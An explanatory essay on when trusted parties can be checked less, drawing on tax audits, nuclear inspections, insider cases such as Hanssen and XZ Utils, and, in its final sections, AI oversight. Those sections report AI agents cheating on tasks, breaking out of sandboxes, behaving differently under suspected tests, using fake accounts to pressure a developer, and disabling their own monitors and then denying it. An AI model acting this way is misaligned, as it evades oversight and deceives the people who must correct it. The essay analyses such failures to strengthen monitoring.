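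Such estimates are rough when wrongdoing is rare. If the 100 random checks find nobody, the trusted tier could still contain up to about 25 wrongdoers (at 95% confidence). A small floor of random checks can show an agency that ordinary cheating has become common, but it can't rule out a few dangerous people.

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) chooses most audits by risk, but its National Research Program also audits a random sample of returns, including some that look ordinary. The program samples some groups more heavily, then weights the results to represent all taxpayers. The IRS uses the findings to estimate how much tax people fail to report and to update the formulas that pick returns for ordinary audits. *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance* (Beer, Erard and colleagues, 2025) cites an IRS estimate that people failed to report $278 billion a year in individual income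 tax for 2014 to 2016, or 16.7% of the tax owed.

Without random audits, the IRS would have hardly any data on the returns that its formulas rate as safe. An earlier random programme last covered returns for 1988, and the IRS abandoned the next round after members of Congress objected to the burden on honest taxpayers. Random audits on that scale resumed with individual returns for 2001, so the IRS went without new data for more than a decade.

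Choosing returns at random doesn't help if auditors can't recognise the evasion in them. In *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* (2021), Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues compared random audits with other IRS data and found that the audits missed most evasion through offshore accounts and through businesses whose profits pass directly to their owners. After correcting for this, they estimated that the top 1% of earners fail to report more than 20% of their income, including 6 percentage points of sophisticated evasion that the random audits had missed. The figures that the IRS uses to decide where to direct its audits therefore underrepresent the people best at hiding income.

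### What an audit does to later behaviour

Random audits also make it easier to measure how people behave after a check, because the people audited are chosen purely by chance. In *The Dynamic Effects of Tax Audits* (2023), Advani, Elming and Shaw used more than 53,000 audits from a British random audit programme. People reported more tax for five years after an audit, but only if the auditors had found errors.

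Beer and colleagues studied ordinary American audits, which the IRS had not assigned at random. They used more than 200 details, including the IRS's risk scores, to match about 17,000 self-employed people audited for 2014 with similar people among 360,000 whom the IRS had not audited. They separated audits that began before the person filed the next year's return from those that began afterwards.

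| Type of audit | When it began | Later change in reported tax |
|---|---|---|
| Face to face | Before the next return | +42% on average over two years |
| Face to face | After the next return | About +21% |
| By post | Before the next return | −3% in the first year, −6% in the second |
| By post | After the next return | +26% in the first year after the audit |

The matching can't rule out differences that the IRS noticed and the researchers didn't. The fall after early postal audits is also small, and Beer and colleagues couldn't explain it. It still matters for a trusted tier, where the remaining checks are often cheap ones. A postal audit costs the IRS about $564, compared with $6,418 for an in-person audit. In a survey, most people who had received a postal audit said they hadn't been audited. If people hardly notice a check, or learn from it that the auditor missed something, it may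 not deter them.

Laboratory experiments have found another problem, which researchers call the bomb-crater effect. Some people report less income straight after an audit because they believe they won't be picked twice in a row, as a soldier might shelter in a fresh crater. They are wrong if each audit is drawn independently at random, because their chance of being picked hasn't changed. An agency that wants its minimum rate of random audits to deter people it has just audited may need to tell them this, and sometimes audit the same person twice.

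### Nuclear inspections at short notice

The IAEA, which inspects nuclear sites, also makes fewer routine visits to states in good standing. To qualify, a state has to accept an additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access, and the IAEA has to conclude that all the state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. The IAEA normally aims to detect any diversion of spent fuel within three months, but it can allow up to a year in a state that qualifies. It carries out some random inspections in place of the routine visits it gives up, often with little or no notice.

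At some plants that make reactor fuel from low-enriched uranium, operators also use what inspectors call a mailbox. They enter the contents of each batch in a secure record before they know whether inspectors will come, and keep the batch on site for an agreed time. Inspectors arrive at random times and compare what they find with the entries. A few visits can represent a year's production because the operator committed to every entry without knowing which ones inspectors would check. By contrast, local governments know the American air monitors' sampling days before anyone decides how much to pollute.

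Random visits can cover only the places on the inspectors' list. Before 1991, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites and found its declared material in order. Iraq was meanwhile running a secret weapons programme, partly in buildings they did not visit at a site they were already inspecting. Random visit dates would not have revealed the programme if inspectors had still gone only to the declared buildings. Largely in response, the IAEA adopted the additional protocol in 1997 to help inspectors find undeclared activities.

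## Cases of trusted insiders and what they can show

Official inquiries, court records and first-hand accounts of individual cases sometimes show how one trusted person did serious harm for years unnoticed. Records of inspection programmes seldom do, though they cover thousands of parties. Four well-documented cases concern an FBI agent, a hospital company's accounts, a volunteer programmer and commuters who didn't know what was in their cars.

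### Robert Hanssen and an agency that trusted its staff

Robert Hanssen joined the FBI in 1976 and began selling secrets to Soviet military intelligence in 1979. He stopped and restarted several times and was still spying for Moscow when the FBI arrested him in February 2001, two months before he had to retire. The Soviet Union executed at least three of the sources he betrayed.

The official inquiry, the Department of Justice OIG's *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003), found that the FBI's internal security relied on trusting employees to stay loyal throughout their careers. Other American intelligence agencies used regular polygraph (lie detector) tests and financial disclosure. The FBI never asked Hanssen for either, and it re-checked his background only once in 25 years. For that 1996 check, investigators spoke mainly to references he had supplied and never interviewed him. The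 FBI's case database recorded who had searched for what, but nobody looked at those records unless someone had made an allegation. Hanssen often searched the database for his own name and address to see whether he was under suspicion.

Neither long service nor good conduct fully explains the light checks on Hanssen. He started spying three years after he joined the FBI, and only eight months after he moved to a counterintelligence squad. He also hacked into colleagues' computers, told outsiders about secret investigations and tried to install password-breaking software, but nobody recorded any of this in his personnel or security file, so his security record looked clean. In 1990 his brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, told a supervisor about unexplained cash, and the supervisor let the matter drop.

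The FBI also trusted itself more than it trusted other agencies. After it arrested the CIA officer Aldrich Ames for spying in 1994, it kept looking for another mole and assumed early on that this one also worked at the CIA. It spent years investigating an innocent CIA officer and never opened even a preliminary inquiry into any of its own employees. In terms of the break-even rule, the closely watched group's share of the wrongdoers was zero.

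The FBI identified Hanssen only in late 2000, when it received information that he was the mole. He later told investigators that he would never have spied if he had thought the risk of detection was very great. A convicted spy's word is weak evidence, but some of his conduct is consistent with this claim. He broke off contact with the KGB in December 1991, just as the FBI and CIA began a new hunt for moles, which he knew about. The Soviet Union was collapsing at the same time, which may have worried him as much. He put the KGB's cash into an account in his own name at a bank a block from FBI headquarters, and he thought that having to disclose his finances would have deterred him more than any other measure.

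### HealthSouth's small entries

Auditors rarely checked assets worth less than $5,000 at HealthSouth, an American chain of rehabilitation hospitals and clinics, so the company kept most of its thousands of fictitious assets below that amount, according to EBSCO's *HealthSouth scandal*. HCCA's *“Gate Keeper” Failures Analyzed Under the Fraud Triangle* dates the fraud from 1996 to 2003.

Some people at HealthSouth were well placed to know what the auditors would skip. CFO, a magazine for finance executives, reports that Bill Owens, the controller and later finance chief, had worked for its auditor, Ernst & Young, for five years before joining the company. Owens later pleaded guilty to fraud. By contrast, the managers in Bowlin's laboratory experiment, who falsified the accounts that auditors considered safe, had to guess where the auditors would look.

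A size threshold is a sensible way to find honest errors, since one large mistake matters more than many small ones. It fails when someone can split a large fraud into small pieces, but splitting creates more false entries, which makes the fraud easier to find by random sampling. Suppose a company has 100,000 small entries, of which 2,000 are false and worth $4,500 each, or $9 million in total. Auditors who look only at entries above $5,000 will miss all the false ones. If they also draw 100 small entries at random, they have an 87% chance of drawing at least one false entry. If they recognise only half of the false entries they draw, they still have a 63% chance of finding one.

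Auditing standards now require some unpredictable testing of this kind. In the United States, the requirement began with SAS 99, a standard issued in October 2002, when the fraud had been running for about six years. International standards have a similar rule. Checking a sample of 100 entries at 15 minutes each takes 25 hours, and in an honest company the auditors will find nothing. They therefore have a reason to keep the sample small, which the rules allow. With only five entries, the chance of drawing a false one in the example falls to 10%.

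Better sampling might not have been enough to catch the fraud at HealthSouth, because even a warning to the auditors did not expose it. In November 1998 an anonymous shareholder wrote to the auditors, Ernst & Young, alleging bookkeeping violations. HealthSouth's top lawyer reportedly promised an internal investigation, but a congressional committee found no record of one, according to the publication CFO. The fraud came to light in March 2003, after Weston Smith, a former finance chief, went to prosecutors.

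In the lawsuits that followed, Ernst & Young accused HealthSouth of hiding the fraud, while HealthSouth accused the auditors of deliberately ignoring it or being negligent (*HealthSouth, former auditor sue each other*, 2005).

### The volunteer who gained control of XZ Utils

XZ Utils is free compression software that many Linux systems use. Lasse Collin was its main developer for years and worked on it unpaid. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs how someone using the name Jia Tan gained Collin's trust and then sabotaged the software.

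Tan sent a harmless first contribution in October 2021, then more useful work. In the spring of 2022, other people complained on the project's mailing list that Collin was too slow and should hand over to someone else. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems and that the project was a hobby. The complainers were probably invented to put pressure on him, since their email addresses appeared almost nowhere else on the internet. By the end of 2022, Tan could change the code directly. The Intercept (2024) explains that a co-maintainer didn't need anyone to approve those changes.

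Tan then waited nearly 14 months before adding a hidden backdoor in February 2024, which would have let an attacker run commands on some Linux computers without logging in. This is very close to Sobel's model of an enemy who behaves well until an important opportunity arrives. The invented complainers suggest a plan from at least early 2022, though Tan could in principle have started out honest. Whoever was behind the name did more than two years of competent work to gain trusted status. That much work would put off most criminals, but not a well-funded organisation that wants access to computers around the world.

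The backdoor lasted about five weeks and reached test versions of Debian and Fedora, two widely used Linux systems. Andres Freund, a software engineer, found it in March 2024 while investigating why logins had become slow. He wasn't checking up on Tan, and if the backdoor had run a little faster, it might have remained for much longer.

### Commuters who carried drugs without knowing

Smugglers at the Mexican border used commuters who were as honest as their background checks suggested and didn't know they were carrying drugs. The gang in El Paso wanted drivers who had a pass for the SENTRI lanes for trusted travelers and kept to a routine. According to WVIA's *At Border, Teacher Becomes Unwitting Drug Smuggler* (2011), lookouts watched the express lane to find them. An FBI informant recorded one of the smugglers, who had tracked one of these commuters, a teacher, for almost a year and compared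 her routine to a clock.

The scheme ran for a little over a year. It began to fail when Mexican soldiers inspecting cars at random on their side of the bridge found over 100 pounds of marijuana in the teacher's boot. Publicity about her arrest and the informant's recordings then led the FBI to the gang. ABA Journal's *Man Convicted in Mexico-US Pot Smuggling Scheme That Ensnared Innocent Drivers* reports that Jesus Chavez pleaded guilty to conspiring to import more than 1,000 kilograms of marijuana and received a 20-year sentence.

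Finding the drugs wasn't enough to expose the scheme, because officials took the drivers for smugglers. A check that finds a violation can still miss the wrongdoer if the trusted person is only a carrier. Mexican authorities jailed a doctor and a colleague travelling with him. American customs officers found marijuana in another commuter's car, and a jury acquitted him at trial.

NBC 5 Dallas-Fort Worth's *Pot Smuggled Into U.S. Via Unsuspecting Commuters* reports that the FBI believed the traffickers moved hundreds of pounds a week. At 100 pounds per car, even 200 pounds a week would mean about 100 trips a year. WVIA mentions five commuters caught with the drugs, including the teacher, which suggests that a commuter was caught on about one trip in twenty. This estimate is rough because it depends on the FBI's figure and the size of each load.

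More inspections in the trusted lanes would find more drugs, but inspecting every car would cancel much of the lanes' benefit. KPBS reported 12.6 million SENTRI vehicle crossings in 2013. An extra minute for each would take 210,000 officer hours, while all of CBP's trusted-traveller programmes saved about 270,000 hours that year. One-minute inspections of one car in a hundred, chosen at random, would take 2,100 hours. If those inspections never missed drugs, a gang making 100 smuggling trips a year would have a 63% chance of losing at least one load.

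Each find would also put an innocent driver under suspicion. inewsource (2023) describes a man living in Tijuana who said smugglers had used him this way. He lost his job during the eight months it took to get his case dismissed. Experts told inewsource that the practice is rare but may be growing. Warning drivers to check their cars would cost little, but San Ysidro, one of the busiest crossings, had no signs telling them to do so.

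### Losses by length of service

*Occupational Fraud 2026*, from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, gives a broader picture than four famous cases because it covers 2,402 ordinary frauds in 143 countries and territories. Among these cases, fraudsters who had worked for their employer longer took more.

| Length of service | Share of cases | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 year | 10% | $50,000 |
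| 1–5 years | 45% | $100,000 |
| 6–10 years | 23% | $138,000 |
| More than 10 years | 21% | $200,000 |

An employer might give lighter checks to everyone with more than ten years' service. If its frauds followed the same pattern, the break-even rule implies that it would catch more fraudsters than with uniform checks only if those employees made up more than 21% of its staff. If every case cost the median for its group, they would account for about 34% of losses, so they would have to make up more than 34% of the staff for this approach to prevent more losses than uniform checks. Both thresholds are probably too low, because lighter checks would leave more frauds by long-serving staff undiscovered and so missing from the figures.

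Promotion could explain most of the gap in the table between the losses caused by new and long-serving employees, even if both groups were checked equally. Long-serving employees have had more time to win promotion, and senior people control more money. ACFE's median loss is $50,000 for ordinary employees, $125,000 for managers and $475,000 for owners and executives. Suppose that 90% of fraudsters in their first year are ordinary employees and 10% are managers, while after ten years 30% are ordinary employees, 45% are managers and 25% are executives. If every case cost the median for its rank, the average loss would rise from about $58,000 in the first year to $190,000 after ten years.

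The median fraud by an ordinary employee lasted 8 months, and the median fraud by an owner or executive lasted 23. Dividing the median losses by these durations gives about $6,000 a month for employees and $21,000 for owners and executives. The higher monthly losses probably reflect greater access. Lighter checks may explain some of the extra time, but executives can also alter records and overrule the people who check them. To separate these effects, researchers would have to compare people in the same job who had served for different lengths of time and faced different checks.

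ACFE also found that only 4% of the fraudsters had a previous fraud conviction and 88% had never been charged with fraud, so a criminal record check would have stopped few of them. Such checks can still be useful. If one employee in 200 has a fraud conviction, people with convictions commit eight times their share of fraud. The checks may also have kept out others who would have stolen.

Many people who have committed fraud have no conviction for an employer to find. Employers referred 54% of the cases to the police or prosecutors, and 72% of those referrals led to a conviction, so about 39% of all the cases ended in one. Mason Wilder, ACFE's research director, says in Security Management's *New Report Highlights Limitations of Relying on Background Screening* (2026) that fraudsters whose employers don't report them can commit fraud again at another company.

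### Checking trusted people again

The obvious remedy for outdated vetting is to vet people again. After Hanssen's arrest, the FBI added a polygraph test to the background checks it ran every five years and introduced random tests between them. FBI managers had proposed random tests after Ames's arrest in 1994, but their superiors refused, mainly because they feared that honest people would fail.

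That fear was reasonable. If 10,000 employees included five spies, and a test failed 80% of spies and 5% of everyone else, it would flag four spies and about 500 innocent people. The FBI had already spent years pursuing an innocent CIA officer, while Ames had passed his polygraph tests. A failed test may justify a closer look at someone's finances or computer use, but it is a poor reason to treat them as a suspect.

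American agencies have since moved towards continuous vetting, in which computers regularly search criminal, financial and other records for new information on people with security clearances. Like CBP's daily checks on trusted travellers, these searches find only what someone has recorded. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) describes how colleagues can keep bad news out of the records. Nidal Hasan, an army psychiatrist who killed 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas in 2009, had openly defended suicide bombing for years. His official evaluations were all positive, partly because a good report made it easier to move him to another base. When Hanssen proved a poor manager, the FBI similarly moved him to a liaison job at the State Department, where nobody evaluated his work for six years.

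Bunn and Sagan's guide for nuclear sites warns that insiders can see where the checks are weak. Insiders were involved in every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. At one Russian institute, people had to pass two radiation monitors on the way to a store of weapons-grade material. Staff switched off the more sensitive monitor on Thursdays because work in the next building kept triggering it, so everyone who worked there knew that Thursday was the best day for a theft.

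They conclude that the people who know most about an organisation's defences should face especially strong monitoring. The Department of Justice OIG similarly recommended that the FBI consider more frequent and more thorough checks on employees with unusually broad access. This fits the deterrence formula, in which the detection probability needed to deter someone depends on what they could gain, however loyal they seem. But it also puts the heaviest checks on the most valued staff, who may resent them. Bunn and Sagan cite a study of computer sabotage by insiders in which 92% of attacks followed a bad experience at work, such as a dismissal or dispute. Organisations should therefore apply such checks to everyone in a role, so that nobody has reason to take them as a personal accusation.

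### Second approvers and zero trust

A two-person rule requires a second person to approve or take part in a sensitive act. If one employee in 1,000 would abuse the access and the second person is chosen at random, only one pair in a million would be two such employees. But dishonest people look for partners. In ACFE's data, 49% of frauds involved two or more people, though some of the partners were customers or suppliers. Frauds by one person had a median loss of $55,000, compared with $324,000 for those involving three or more.

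Coercion can also defeat a two-person rule. In 2004, robbers took £26 million from the Northern Bank in Belfast, where two managers had to work together to open the vault. Bunn and Sagan report that the robbers kidnapped the families of both managers to force them to help. Prosecutors later charged one of the managers with taking part willingly, but a court acquitted him.

At XZ Utils, a two-person rule would have required Collin or another volunteer to review all of Tan's work. Collin had given Tan a larger role because he had too little time himself, and even a second reviewer might have missed the sabotage. Five days after adding the backdoor, Tan introduced a deliberate error that disabled another security feature. The *Timeline of the xz open source attack* notes that Collin is recorded as accepting the change, and suggests that he probably missed the error. A second approval helps only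 if the approver has the time and knowledge to find what is wrong.

Zero trust is an approach to computer security that gives no one lasting access just because they are inside the organisation's network or using one of its machines. The American standards agency NIST set out the design in Special Publication 800-207, *Zero Trust Architecture* (2020). Each time someone asks for a file or service, the system decides whether to allow it. It may consider who is asking, the state of their device, what they are asking for and their past behaviour.

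A zero trust system can still check some requests more lightly than others, depending on risk. In one version described by NIST, the system scores each request and allows it if the score is high enough. An employee who opens their usual files on a familiar laptop may not notice the check, but may have to prove their identity again after asking for hundreds of unfamiliar files. The system still relies on past conduct, but it scores each request separately instead of relying on one judgement for years.

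This could have helped against Hanssen, who read thousands of documents he didn't need for his work, but it would have done little against Tan, whose role was to change the software. NIST acknowledges that someone with valid credentials can still access whatever their account permits. A patient insider can also stay within their normal pattern, or widen it slowly so that the score never drops.

Zero trust is also expensive for an organisation with old systems. It has to identify all its devices and data, decide who needs access to what, and keep the system that makes these decisions secure and running. In 2003 the FBI told the Department of Justice's inspector general that it made no business sense to fix its old case database, because a replacement was on the way. It abandoned that replacement in 2005. Route Fifty's *Auditors give FBI tech fixes mixed marks* (2007) reports that, six years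 after Hanssen's arrest, the inspector general found that security was better but some improvements were incomplete.

### Why cases can't show how often trust fails

The four cases show that lighter checks can conceal serious wrongdoing. They can't show how often this happens, because investigators and journalists write about the cases where trust failed. Thousands of other FBI agents worked under the same light checks as Hanssen, and many software projects have given control to volunteers who never abused it. An organisation that treated all of these people as likely traitors would lose a lot of useful work, but no inquiry measures that loss.

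Famous cases also make routine checks look less effective than they are. Regular checks on the trusted party exposed none of the four, but a fraud that such checks catch in its first month seldom becomes famous. Fear of the checks also stops some people from ever starting, which leaves no case to study.

Warning signs are also easier to recognise afterwards. ACFE reports that 39% of fraudsters lived beyond their means. Suppose 1% of employees are fraudsters and 10% of honest employees also appear to live beyond their means. If an employer investigated everyone who showed this sign, only about 4% of them would be fraudsters.

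The same problem affects claims about what heavier checks would have caught. The Department of Justice OIG concluded that a review of Hanssen's database searches would have flagged him for investigation. That seems likely, given how often he searched for himself and for the places where he exchanged packages with the KGB. But the number of investigations such a review would require also depends on how many honest agents had looked up their own names or read cases out of curiosity. An agency with old search records could apply a proposed rule to them and count the people it would have had to investigate.

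## AI systems that are watched less as they earn trust

Companies and public agencies have begun to loosen their checks on AI systems that build up a good record, much as employers do with staff. In October 2026, Utah let an AI from the company Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of oversight. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, which limits the harm it can do.

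If physicians find no serious errors in the first 100 patients, the true error rate could still be as high as 3% (at 95% confidence). After 500 patients with no serious errors, the upper limit is 0.6%. That may be good enough for acne creams, but an AI with that error rate would make about 300 serious errors in its next 50,000 patients, and physicians would see only the ones in the weekly sample.

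The sample also matters because the error rate can change. Suppose physicians check 50 cases a week, and errors rise to 2% after a software update. They have a 64% chance of seeing at least one error in the first week and a 95% chance within three weeks.

Utah had already allowed an AI from another company, Doctronic, to renew prescriptions for 192 drugs. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. But Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* describes a review of the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, then of a random sample of about 10%. Counting by class is more cautious, because a good record with blood pressure drugs is weak evidence that the AI will do well with antidepressants.

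Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew in the first five months. When the first physician didn't approve a renewal, a second reviewed it, and in 97% of cases at least one of them found the renewal appropriate. The sample was small, and the 97% probably overstates the AI's accuracy, because no second physician reviewed the renewals that the first had approved. Sending some of those to a second physician would show how often the first missed a mistake.

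### How users relax their own checks

Individual users also loosen their checks with experience. The AI company Anthropic studied how people supervise Claude Code, its programming tool, which runs an AI agent that carries out multi-step tasks largely by itself. The study, reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), describes "a steady accumulation of trust". According to a summary by jc-aiwiki, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 or more did so in above 40%.

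Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, with the rate rising from 5% to about 9%. They seem to have switched from approving each step to watching for problems, so lighter checks beforehand didn't necessarily mean less supervision overall.

The study is imperfect evidence of growing trust. Claude Code asked for approval of every action by default at the time, so some users may have changed a setting they never liked. The comparison also covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time of the study must have used the tool several times a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to skip approvals from the start.

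Approvals can also lose their value when users give so many that they stop reading what they approve, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue". The company has since made automated checks the default on several plans. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of requests and that the automated checks did at least as well as manual review on every measure it tested. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, since it also found that business customers using the automated mode produce about 25% more code changes.

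Users may still be paying attention even though they approve 97% of requests. A careful user would approve that many if 97% were harmless. But someone who refuses 3% of requests at random would have the same approval rate and stop only 3% of the harmful ones. Anthropic would need to know which requests were harmful to tell these users apart.

### When lighter checks for an AI make sense

An operator with thousands of agents can't have people read everything they do. About 50 agent runs a week reach human reviewers at Anthropic, according to ai.rud.is (2026), which summarises the company's August 2026 risk report. When reviewers can read so little, it makes sense for them to spend most of their time on the systems that fail most.

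AI models differ greatly in how often they cheat at tasks when working as agents. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published test results for 25 scenarios in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Gemini 3.8 Flash, also from Google, cheated in 62.8%.

Suppose an operator gives 500 tasks to each of the two Google models and has time to review 200 runs. At Gray Swan's rates, it would find about 71 cases of cheating if it reviewed 100 runs of each model, and about 126 if it reviewed only Gemini 3.8 Flash. But reviewing only Flash would teach it nothing about Gemini 4 Neon, so it should still review a few random Neon runs to measure how often that model cheats.

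Many known failures also don't look strategic. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open. The same outside partner had built all four tests. Failures like these tend to recur under the same conditions, as honest errors do, so past incidents are a good guide to where reviewers should look next.

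### A record belongs to one version

An AI product may switch to a new model several times a year, while an employee with ten years' service is still the same person. In one set of tests, researchers put models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit what a model can reach. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios. A later version, Claude Mythos 5.2, did so in 3.1%, as Help Net Security reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

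An operator who judged Mythos 5.2 by the older model's record would have expected about twelve times as many violations as there were. That mistake would only have wasted some checks. If an update instead made a model worse by the same factor, an operator relying on the old record would give light checks to a system that needed heavy ones.

A maker's reputation is not a reliable substitute for a model's own record. Google's two models were almost 55 percentage points apart in Gray Swan's tests, but a rule that gave lighter checks to all of a company's models would have put both in the same tier.

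Users may nevertheless carry their trust over from one model to the next. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest uninterrupted stretches of work in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45, and the growth was smooth across model releases. Anthropic took this as a sign that models could already handle more independence than users gave them. The smooth growth also suggests that most users didn't go back to closer supervision when the model changed.

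Making each new version earn trust from scratch would be safer but slow. To show with 95% confidence that a model fails in fewer than one run in 1,000, an operator needs about 3,000 runs without a failure, and for one in 10,000, about 30,000. A busy coding agent might get through that many in days, but physicians could hardly review 30,000 prescriptions for every update. A faster approach would be to run the new version on cases from the old version's record, then review its real work closely for a while. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues for staged deployment and "recurrent authorization", meaning that an AI's permission to operate would need regular renewal.

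### When a model suspects a test

Much of an AI system's record comes from tests before its release, and a model may behave differently if it recognises them. The UK AI Security Institute tests new models for the British government. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in one of the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. The Institute for Security and Technology cites Anthropic's figure of about 29% for the earlier Mythos Preview, though the two tests may not be comparable.

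Sobel's model of an enemy who behaves well until it matters helps explain why a clean record is weaker evidence when an AI system can suspect it is being tested. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a system is deceptive, meaning that it would misbehave in 20% of runs where it didn't suspect a test and in none where it did. If it never suspected a test, 100 clean runs would almost rule out deception. If it suspected a test in 96% of runs, only about four of the 100 would be informative, and the chance that it is deceptive would fall from 1% to about 0.45%.

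This example rests on the most pessimistic reading of the 96% figure. A model can mention that it might be in a test and still act as it otherwise would have. Suspicion also matters less if the model is just as suspicious during ordinary work, since it would then behave well there too. The danger comes from a model that can tell tests from ordinary work. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that AISI found models sometimes behave differently depending on whether someone is monitoring them.

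Anthropic and AISI have disagreed about how to interpret one such improvement. In a security exercise, AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network and deliberately gave it internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. It used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, much like the invented complainers who pressured Lasse Collin at XZ Utils.

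Newer models behaved better, but the company and the institute disagree on whether the cause was improved training or the models recognising the evaluation (XenoSpectrum, *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code*, 2026). Improved training would justify lighter checks, but if the models recognised the test, an operator would have learned little from their better behaviour.

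Records from real work, such as those from Utah's patients, avoid much of this problem, but they can't show what a model would do with opportunities it has never had.

### Good behaviour and limited ability

A clean record can also mean that a system wasn't capable of serious wrongdoing. A misaligned model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. One argument in Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* is that experience with earlier Anthropic models suggests severe and pervasive misalignment is unlikely to have gone unnoticed in the current ones. The report also acknowledges that models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they get larger.

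Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this part of the report for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, they agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm was probably low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to the safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell.

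The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though METR says that the company redacted nothing and that the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

If METR is right, loosening checks on these models over time would be a mistake unless something else about them improved. Trust based on a model's limited ability should decrease as that ability grows, even if its record stays perfect. Ability also affects how well checks work. Recent incidents left plenty of evidence in logs and in the models' written reasoning, and *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) concludes that current models still seem relatively bad at hiding misbehaviour from human reviewers. That supports relying on logs to check current models, but a more capable model might leave fewer traces.

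### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its agents had interfered with the systems that monitored them (Korea Times, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*, 2026). On 3 October an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol switched off security alerts while fixing a testing system, possibly because it had been told not to send messages on the workplace chat app. Three days later an agent running on GPT-6 Astra removed its monitor while copying code from another project, then told the programmer that it hadn't.

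OpenAI had also seen several other cases of agents starting software with monitoring switched off. According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026), OpenAI didn't consider the two October incidents among its most severe. Zorz's *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) points out that both happened during routine coding work, the kind of work where an operator would be most tempted to relax its checks.

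OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation. The agents may have followed their instructions too zealously, or they may have had a tendency to avoid monitoring. The false denial fits the second explanation somewhat better, but an agent can give a wrong account of its work without intending to deceive. If the cause was excessive zeal, similar cases should turn up where instructions are ambiguous, and reviewers can look there. A tendency to avoid monitoring would be harder to find, because the agent would be removing the evidence.

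The operator can protect itself without knowing the cause. Rein argues that companies should treat the tools that record what agents do as security-critical infrastructure. An agent that fixes a testing system shouldn't have permission to change the alerts about its own behavior, just as an employee shouldn't edit the log of their own database searches. An operator can also treat a gap in the logs as a reason for a full review. Otherwise an agent could build up a perfect record because nothing was monitoring it.

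### Many copies with the same faults

Most organisations that use an AI model run many copies of it, which changes some of the calculations made for human insiders. A two-person rule helps only to the extent that the two approvers have different faults, so it protects much less when both are copies of one model. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that a model would abuse its access, the chance that two copies both would is probably close to one in 1,000, because if one would, the other probably would too. For two independent approvers with the same odds, the chance would be one in a million.

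Shared faults also make random checks more useful. Suppose a model runs a million sessions a month and a fault shows up in one in 10,000, or about 100 sessions. If reviewers check a random 3% of sessions and always recognise the fault, they have a 95% chance of finding at least one case. The developer can then look for the same fault in every copy of the model. Catching one of 100 dishonest employees, by contrast, might leave the other 99 in place.

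This works only for faults that appear in ordinary sessions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* lists as a limitation that some misalignment may appear only in particular contexts and be harder to find than the company expects. If a fault appears only when a model gets unusually broad access, even a million ordinary sessions may contain no example of it.

The threat of checks may also restrain an AI less than it restrains a person. An employee who steals risks a salary and perhaps prison, but it is unclear what a model would lose if caught, so the deterrence condition from the inspection games may not apply. Operators therefore need checks that catch or stop harm, and shouldn't count on deterrence.

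Unlike an employee, a new model may have learned about its monitoring from its training data. ai.rud.is notes that Anthropic left specific weaknesses in its monitoring out of the public report, partly to keep them out of such data.

### Checking everything automatically

The strongest reason for checking trusted parties less is that checks are expensive, but some checks on AI systems have become very cheap. When Anthropic investigated the four break-ins, it first scanned about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did. That scan missed a group of tests with internet access, including one that contained the fourth incident. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs such as web addresses and had Claude review the 9.2 million (about 2%) that the search flagged. It found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

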